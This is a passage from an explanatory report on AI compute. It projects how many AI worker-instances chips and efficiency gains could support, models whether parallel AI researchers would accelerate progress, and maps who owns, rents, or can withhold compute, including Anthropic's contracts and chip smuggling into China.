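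The share of compute left for inference could fall. In Dean's scenario for the end of 2027, the leading company uses about 20% of its compute to serve customers and 6% to run AI researchers. Research experiments take 35%, and generating training data takes 20%. The share for inference could also rise if customers paid enough for the work. But a developer that already uses half its chips for inference can at most double that share, while the other factors can grow year after year.

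### What could slow the supply of chips

Epoch AI illustrates where increasing returns could lead with an imaginary economy in which AIs make chips and the chips run more AIs. Each time the stock of chips doubles, so does the compute available for training, and growth speeds up without limit. Epoch AI assumes that chips never wear out and that making them takes only AI labour. Real chipmakers also need factories, materials, electricity and a lot of money.

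Only a few companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply in 2025. They can't get much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on new production lines. Prices jumped in early 2026, and by May memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Ordinary memory is also scarce. TrendForce reported in July that Nvidia was putting less of it in its next generation of systems to keep deliveries on schedule.

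*Advanced packaging* joins the processor and its memory so that data can move quickly between them. The same four companies used over 90% of the capacity for the main packaging method in 2025, but only about 12% of the capacity for making advanced processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of both. Dean reports that it planned to expand packaging by 1.6 times per year through 2026. In January 2026, TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on all kinds of expansion, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

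Chip manufacturing could later become the tightest limit. Chipmakers can still switch production lines from phone and laptop processors to AI processors, but Dean expects them to run out of lines to switch after 2027. Growth in chip production would then slow from 1.65 times per year to about 1.25.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on very large training runs, and projected that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. Growth has been much faster. The world's AI chips already drew over 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips. If 42 million H100e are running at the end of 2026 and energy efficiency improves by 30%, AI will need roughly 40 gigawatts worldwide. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the country could reach Epoch AI's 2030 figure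 four years early.

Dean also projected that 40 million H100e would use 29 gigawatts in 2026, which now looks too low by about a quarter. Companies have found enough electricity so far, though this may become harder. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could get much more power from new gas or solar plants, but only three to five years after deciding to build them.

Chips can't run AI instances until they are installed in a data centre. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took weeks. Constructing the buildings takes longer. Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon in April 2026 for several gigawatts, but Amazon aims to bring only one gigawatt of its Trainium chips online in 2026, and the rest will arrive over several years. Even so, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data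 centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. At those rates, computing power per watt at the largest site grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion per year in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output and most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Dean had predicted $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027. The world is getting about as many chips as he expected, but at a much higher cost.

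Money looks like the hardest of these limits to overcome. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 1.8-fold per year for the computing power added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold. From $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach $1.8 trillion in 2027 and $3.2 trillion in 2028, or about 3% of world output. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing at such a pace unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A single developer could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only until there are few left to take. OpenAI's compute, for example, has grown about fourfold per year.

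The stock would keep growing even if spending stayed at its 2026 level. Companies would add about 47 million H100e in 2027 and 65 million in 2028, because each dollar would buy more performance. The total sold would reach 165 million by the end of 2028, more than eight times the total at the end of 2025.

### A three-year projection

The table applies these rates from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. It assumes that the AI stays at the level of GPT-5 and that half of all chips were used for inference at the start.

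| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips, per year | × 1.5 | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |
| Better chips, per year | × 1.35 | × 1.4 | × 1.45 |
| Less computation for the same work, per year | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | × 5 |
| Share on inference after three years | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Workers after three years** | **× 14** | **× 210** | **× 3,300** |

The low values for chips match spending that stops growing after 2026. The middle values match spending that grows by about 50% per year in 2027 and 2028, and the high values continue the recent trend. A financial crash or a war over Taiwan could push the supply of chips below the low case.

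For efficiency, the low and middle values are the bottom and centre of Tadepalli's range. The high value of 5 is below his upper limit of 7.5 because sustaining that pace for three years seems much less likely than reaching it briefly. The measured improvement in efficiency already includes models that cost less to run because developers trained them for longer, so the table has no separate line for gains from extra training.

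In the middle case, the number of instances grows about 210-fold over three years, or about 6-fold per year. This combines 4.9-fold growth from more chips, 2.7-fold from better chips and 15.6-fold from more efficient models. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 25-fold growth per year, which would give almost 16,000 times as many instances after three years, about five times the high case.

The factors are unlikely to all take their low values or all take their high ones. If they vary independently, a more reasonable range is about 40 to 1,800. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from efficiency, which multiplies the number by anything from 3 to 125, while more and better chips together multiply it by between 8 and 18.

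Suppose OpenAI could support between one million and ten million worker-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its stock of chips grows as fast as the world's. In the middle case, it could support between 210 million and 2.1 billion three years later, but these workers could do only what GPT-5 could do in 2025. If OpenAI instead used all the efficiency gains to let better models think for longer, the number would grow only as fast as its chips, to between 13 million and 135 million.

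The high case may also assume less computation than useful thinking requires. If GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters and writes 2.7 million tokens per workday, it uses about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time. Over eight hours, that averages 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, already near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the human brain. Another 125-fold reduction would bring it to about 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a fiftieth of his lowest figure. GPT-5 can't do everything a brain does, so such a reduction may still be possible for some kinds of work, but it would be surprising if it were possible for all of them.

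## How much more work do extra copies get done?

Two AI copies get twice as much done as one only if their work is separate. Twice as many translators, for example, can handle twice as many documents. But some steps in designing an aircraft or a new AI model depend on the results of others. A million worker-equivalents assigned to one such project could achieve far less than a million people working on separate tasks.

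### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, describes this limit. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that extra workers can shorten, and *S* the factor by which they speed up that share. Then:

**Overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f / S)**

Suppose a project would take one worker 1,000 days, and copies of that worker could divide up 900 of them. The other 100 days are steps that must happen in order. With 1,000 copies, the project takes 100.9 days. With a million copies it takes just over 100, so the additional 999,000 copies save less than a day. If the copies could divide up all but one of the 1,000 days, going from 1,000 copies to a million would only roughly double the speed.

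In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 65% faster. He calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same as AI improves. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* uses a more general model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

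An owner could split a million copies into groups of 1,000 and give each group its own project. Total output would keep growing as copies were added, as long as there were enough worthwhile projects. Amdahl's law would still limit how soon each project could finish, which matters most when later work depends on the result, as in AI research.

### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

Research also suffers from duplication in a way that ordinary production doesn't. A second robot factory makes more robots, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

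Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work, because they have the same weights and tend to have the same biases. Trammell thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Shared biases can also limit how much accuracy improves when copies' estimates are averaged. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million copies is only about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones.

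Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Eight workers form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and a million form about 500 billion. Workers in a large group can't all consult each other, so they need coordinators, who take time to divide up the work and can become a bottleneck.

### The software feedback loop

These limits affect forecasts of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI researchers improve AI software, the better software allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and progress keeps speeding up. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the size of the research workforce, then:

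**Improvement in A per unit of time = A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger workforce speeds up research. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further improvements become to find as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the effective workforce. Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort.

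Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow down.

Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, based on recent progress. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

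A value of 1.40 for λ looks too high for a workforce of copies, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly in the same period and may have caused some of the progress that the method credits to research, which could explain the high estimates.

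The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but the forecast pace also depends on λ, which measures how much extra parallel workers add. With *r* unchanged, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast if λ = 1 and β is reduced in proportion, and about 44 months if λ = 0.5.

Nine doublings would also make the effective workforce about 500 times as large, increasing it from Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers to about 10 billion. They concede that the model may fail for very large workforces. Economists have tested it on growth rates of a few percent per year. It also implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in a finite time, but researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and chip speed is limited.

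### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell adds this limit to the model by introducing *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. Without such tools, he argues, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

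In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research workforce or the technology for using it. In the formula above, that means replacing *E* with the smaller of *E* and a ceiling *P*, the largest workforce that research can use productively at one time. Whether progress runs away now depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds.
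- If it rises somewhat more slowly, an intelligence explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The result is sensitive to small differences in how much each doubling of software quality raises the ceiling. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and a workforce already at the ceiling, a rise of 80% per doubling means progress takes about 35 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. If the rise is 65% or less, progress doesn't accelerate at all.

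Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He thinks history offers little evidence, because a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

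Trammell's argument weakens forecasts of runaway progress without refuting them. If *r* is below 1, his model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. If *r* is above 1, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, so he mainly objects to claims about its timing.

The calculations so far assume that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli also models the case where some tasks still need people. AI becomes much more productive at its own tasks, but if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, growth eventually slows because there aren't enough people to do them. More copies of the AI don't help with those tasks.

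### Running researchers or running experiments

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If a developer uses all its chips to run AI researchers, the researchers can think of ideas but can't test them. Some tests are slow no matter how many chips are free. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

This competition is why the compute forecast for AI 2027 gives only 6% of the leading company's compute to running AI researchers at the end of 2027, while experiments get 35%. If research output depends on both according to a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, and this split maximizes output, then doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only about 11%. If the company took the compute for the extra researchers from experiments, output would fall by about 6%.

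How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, research output can't rise past a certain limit unless compute grows too. The table shows the effect of having 100 times as many researchers but the same compute for experiments, assuming the two have equal weight.

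| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 35 | no limit |
| 1 | × 10 | no limit |
| 0.89 | × 7 | × 325 |
| 0.5 | × 1.98 | × 2 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0.5. In the row for 0.89, there is still a ceiling, but it is very high.

The values 2.58 and 0.89 come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company responds by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The main estimate, 2.58, means that when staff become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

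The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that as the best models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Computing power got cheaper, but near-frontier experiments grew so quickly that their price rose faster than wages. Companies still didn't replace these experiments with more staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

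The two estimates reach opposite conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about the size of experiment researchers need. Cheaper compute has let researchers run far more experiments if small ones are enough, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Neither estimate is strong. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they say could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of the dividing line of 1.

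The second estimate also casts some doubt on the first. Whitfill and Wu explain that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but the result changes completely. The first estimate has better data, though. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown whether a large AI workforce would quickly run short of compute for experiments.

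Developers could work around a compute shortage by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, the same compute can run 1,000 times as many. Switching to small experiments raises output only once, so it removes the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at drawing conclusions from them.

AI systems might also choose better experiments, a skill that researchers call *taste*. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill and finds that the benefit doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. One version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, had assumed a doubling every 8 points or so. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. This result assumes that the trend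 continues throughout the forecast, and the study doesn't measure every part of research taste.

### Experiments with groups of agents

In studies of agents working together, the benefit depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They tried teams whose members worked separately, teams with a coordinator, teams that discussed the problem, and teams that combined coordination and discussion. On average, the teams' success rates were almost the same as a single agent's, but the results varied widely.

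Teams did best at financial analysis, where a coordinator could give one agent the company's filings, another the news about it and a third its operations. This raised the average score by 81%, from 0.35 to 0.63. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked materials that everyone could already see, and only the third did any necessary work.

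Teams did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software. The gains from using a team tended to disappear once a single agent could complete about 45% of a set of tasks. Agents that worked separately and then had their answers joined together had an average success rate of 37%, compared with 47% for a single agent. Teams with a coordinator averaged 46%, and teams that discussed the problem averaged 48%.

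These results don't directly show what happens when an owner adds compute, because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each team member had less than a single agent did. Most teams had four agents or fewer. In a separate test with up to nine, the older of two Google models did best with seven agents, while one kind of team using the newer model did best with fewer. All the models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may coordinate better because some developers now train them to work in groups.

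In a small test, Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing different models in a team to avoid shared blind spots. Mixed teams that discussed the problem improved by two percentage points on average, and the stronger model in each team accounted for most of that gain. Mixed teams with a coordinator did about 13 points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web application, and repeated this for eight applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the most efficient size, but the total kept rising as they added agents. Since the job was the same each time, using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean that a group got more done for its tokens. A better test would compare how good the applications were and how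 long they took to build.

None of these experiments used anywhere near the 10,000 agents that OpenAI says worked together on a mathematical problem. That case shows that a large group can succeed, but there was no comparison with smaller groups, so we can't tell how much the extra agents contributed.

### What OpenAI gets for its spending

Some evidence about agents in ordinary use comes from OpenAI, which reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents run, including time spent on failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

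If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's workday, OpenAI's agents would raise its research labour to 4.1 times what the staff provide alone. If it were worth a fifth as much, the increase would be only 62%. Research would probably speed up by less than the labour grows, because it also needs experiments.

The compute used to run AI agents has grown much faster than any plausible measure of results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents and similar tools grew 100-fold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Rapid growth from such a low base may show only that researchers have started using a new tool.

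Going by the figures in Gear Live (2026), among OpenAI researchers who use coding agents, one at the 90th percentile spends almost 12 times as much as one at the median, but might not get 12 times as much done, because someone still has to choose the tasks and judge the results. OpenAI's definition of its "automated research intern" covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

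### Advantages that human teams lack

Copies also avoid some of the problems that make large human organisations inefficient. A company doesn't have to recruit or train them one by one. Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same weights and background information, and can share code and experiment records immediately. They also presumably won't leave to start a competitor. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase the number that can work together productively, though he thinks this would be a one-time gain.

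Sharing everything still becomes impractical in a very large group. If each of a million copies wrote a 1,000-token report every day, each copy would have to read a billion tokens a day, hundreds of times Epoch AI's estimate for a whole workday. Some copies would have to summarize the reports, and a summary can leave out details that another copy needs. Developers could avoid some of this reading by training useful discoveries into the model's weights, which would pass them on to every new copy.

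Copies may also become more varied than people. They are much less varied now, but Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train members of an AI team to think in very different ways, because neural networks are easier to change than human brains.

Speed may be the greatest advantage. An owner can run fewer copies at a higher speed, which reduces total output but shortens the steps that have to happen in order. Suppose that 80 of the 100 sequential days in the 1,000-day project are spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. A million copies at human speed would need 100 days. A thousand copies at 50 times human speed would finish in about 22 days, even though they provide only a twentieth as much labour.

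Making the copies even faster would save less than two more days, because experiments take up almost all the remaining time. Some experiments can run at the same time, but others depend on earlier results. A training run is also a long series of calculations in which each step depends on the one before. Trammell notes that more chips let researchers run more of these series at once, but shortening any one of them requires better technology, such as faster chips.

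## Who owns the compute, and who uses it?

AI chips often run the models of a company that does not own them. That company decides what the chips are used for, but the owner can switch them off. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but they owned very little of it. Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used.

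### The owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead mainly to the TPU chips Google designs itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and CoreWeave about 850,000.

Epoch AI starts these estimates with the number of chips each maker sold, which it works out mostly from revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely says how much each customer buys, though it does say that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits up that half using analysts'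 estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

The estimate for CoreWeave is the easiest to check, because the company publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts. At typical rental prices, Epoch AI's estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers publish much less. Oracle's share for 2024 is based on one research firm's estimate, and the split of AMD's chips in 2025 is extrapolated from the year before. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

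The figures can also make ownership look clearer than it is. Epoch AI assigns each data centre to one company even when outside investors own part of it, and some owners have pledged their chips as security for loans.

### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of SpaceX.

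| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent company |
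| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its own |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centres that Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI's figure comes from the electrical capacity it disclosed, which Epoch AI assumes is the power drawn by the computing equipment. If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, including cooling, the true figure could be up to 30% lower. For Anthropic, part of Epoch AI's evidence in May was an internal memo written by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

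The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the weakest. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but it doesn't say how the other half is split between DeepMind and products such as search and advertising. For Meta, outside estimates from mid-2025 put about half of its compute in frontier AI and half in the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since given its AI laboratory more, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

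The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute then running if chips take one quarter to enter service. This fits Epoch AI's finding in May that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A delay of two quarters would put the share at 51%, more than half, but CoreWeave's installation times favour the shorter delay.

The totals also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about a quarter to each developer's compute, which would raise the five developers' share from 38% to 43%. The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

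### Who can withhold compute?

A model needs several parties to cooperate before it can run, and each has a different kind of power over it.

Chipmakers control the supply of new chips. Nvidia designs chips, but it depends on TSMC to manufacture them and on a few other companies for memory. Anthropic warned investors about this dependence in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports Anthropic's warning that most of the capacity for making advanced chips is in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage. A chipmaker can refuse or delay an order, but the chips it has already delivered keep working.

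Chipmakers can also lose track of what they have sold. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000.

The owner of a data centre has the most direct control, because it can disconnect particular machines within minutes. But the building, the chips and the model may each have a different owner. Forkast describes an arrangement in which a company created for the purpose buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, while Broadcom's credit rating backs the debt. The operator of the building could then switch off chips that investors own and Anthropic uses to run its models.

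An electricity supplier can cut power to a whole data centre but not to a single model running there, and backup generators may keep the site running for a while. Electricity companies have more influence over new data centres, which can't open without a grid connection. In June 2026 the US energy regulator told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to use less power when demand on the grid is highest.

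A cloud tenant decides which programs run on the machines it rents. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and moves it between uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Up to another 7% went to serving free users, and the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even.

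The developer holds the model's weights and decides who may use them. It gives up some of this control when a cloud company hosts the model. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but, according to Epoch AI, doesn't have operational control over the chips that run the models. A developer that publishes its weights gives up far more control, because anyone with enough chips can run the model without asking.

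The government of either the exporting or the importing country can block a sale of chips. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

### Developers with landlords

Because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, they need other companies' cooperation to run their own models. Anthropic's prospectus makes its position unusually clear. An amended version puts its spending commitments at about $895 billion at the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware lists the largest contracts:

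| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | only on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
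| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | after a serious breach or missed delivery dates |

Most of these terms bind Anthropic, which owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Long contracts also give it some security, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this may not be enough. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build competing models and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (prospectus, quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They also learn how much compute Anthropic needs, which could help them compete with it.

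The contract with SpaceXAI gives the owner of the compute the clearest right to leave. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026) in May, the price was $1.25 billion a month and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which they expect in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end the expanded deal on 90 days' notice.

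At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. From early 2027, SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, will be able to withdraw a very large part of Anthropic's capacity with three months' warning, but Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. In June, before the deal more than doubled, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move to another supplier would cost $3–5 billion. Such a move would also require another supplier to have enough free chips.

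SpaceXAI has good reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant, since it would otherwise give up $37 billion a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have even more to lose, because they have invested in Anthropic, use its models and earn fees by reselling them. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through these three companies' clouds. Anthropic has also spent years building software that moves its work among four makes of chip, so losing one supplier wouldn't stop all of it.

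Anthropic might also lose compute because it can't pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can use less or leave with little notice, while much of the company's own spending is fixed. Reuters reported, from an earlier draft of the prospectus, that for about 80% of its commitments, Anthropic either couldn't cancel or would owe the money regardless of use.

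Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on its competitors. It obtains chips itself and installs them in data centres that other companies run. Fewer of the companies it rents from will then sell rival models.

OpenAI's terms are less well known, because it filed its prospectus confidentially. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have supplied most of its compute, and it has added Google and Amazon. Oracle has come to depend on OpenAI, its largest cloud customer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Nvidia computing power Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 went to one campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Oracle would probably struggle to find another customer for that much compute at short notice.

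### How much does China have?

Chinese companies had roughly 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. That is about 9% of all AI compute ever sold and only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. About 400,000 H100e came from legal purchases of Nvidia chips. Most of the other legal supply, about 800,000, probably came from Huawei.

Smugglers brought in the rest of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China in violation of American export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total and about as much as SpaceXAI had. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than all the others in the country.

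Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe missing or diverted chips totaling about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected, and arrived at about 530,000. The second starts with the dozens of dealers in banned chips that reporters have counted inside China. Multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, and adding some for buyers who don't use dealers, gives about 700,000.

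Both calculations rest on thin evidence. Two cases, neither proven in court, account for almost 90% of the 282,000. One is prosecutors' accusation that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment, and the other is Megaspeed's missing processors. The share of smuggling that is detected is mostly a guess, with a median of 25% that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives the range for this share as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. On the Chinese side, the estimated number of chips per dealer ranges from about 200 to 12,000 a year.

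Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the interval. The lower bound of the combined interval is 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the original two. Since both methods measure the same thing and could both be too high, the combined interval may be too narrow.

Other evidence does point to large-scale smuggling. A study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, well within Epoch AI's interval.

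Chinese developers can also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which is generally legal. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of Oracle's customers. China's figure of 1.9 million doesn't include these rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because otherwise it can't know what Chinese firms do with American compute.

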